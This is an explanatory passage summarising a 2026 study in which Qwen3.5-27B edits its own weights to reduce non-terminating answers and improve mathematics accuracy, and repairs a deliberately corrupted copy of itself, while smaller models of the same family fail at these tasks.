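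In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its hidden states and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to change its weights and test the result, but the software blocked gradients and training. One of its tools was the same kind of edit that Bolla and colleagues used, which weakens a matrix's output in a chosen direction.

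Many of the model's failures were answers that never ended. In one case it repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. Its best edit reduced such failures and raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before submitting an edit, the model received the result of a test on reserved problems and could withdraw. It withdrew in five of the first eight such sessions, and two of the three edits it submitted produced statistically significant improvements. The test has the same purpose as the control images in Arachne, but here the model being repaired decides what to do with the result.

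Smaller models of the same family could not do this. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model withdrew its edits after they reduced its accuracy to zero in its own tests. The 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although each smaller model had only one session on its own weights.

They also gave the 27B model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one MLP matrix with noise. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model found the matrix and wrote new values without seeing the originals. The copy's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 0% to 33%. On six sets of image problems, which the model had not used for the repair, the copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

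The noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation, so a simple search for unusually large values could probably also have located the damage. Improving the undamaged model was a harder test of diagnosis, because that model had no deliberately added fault.
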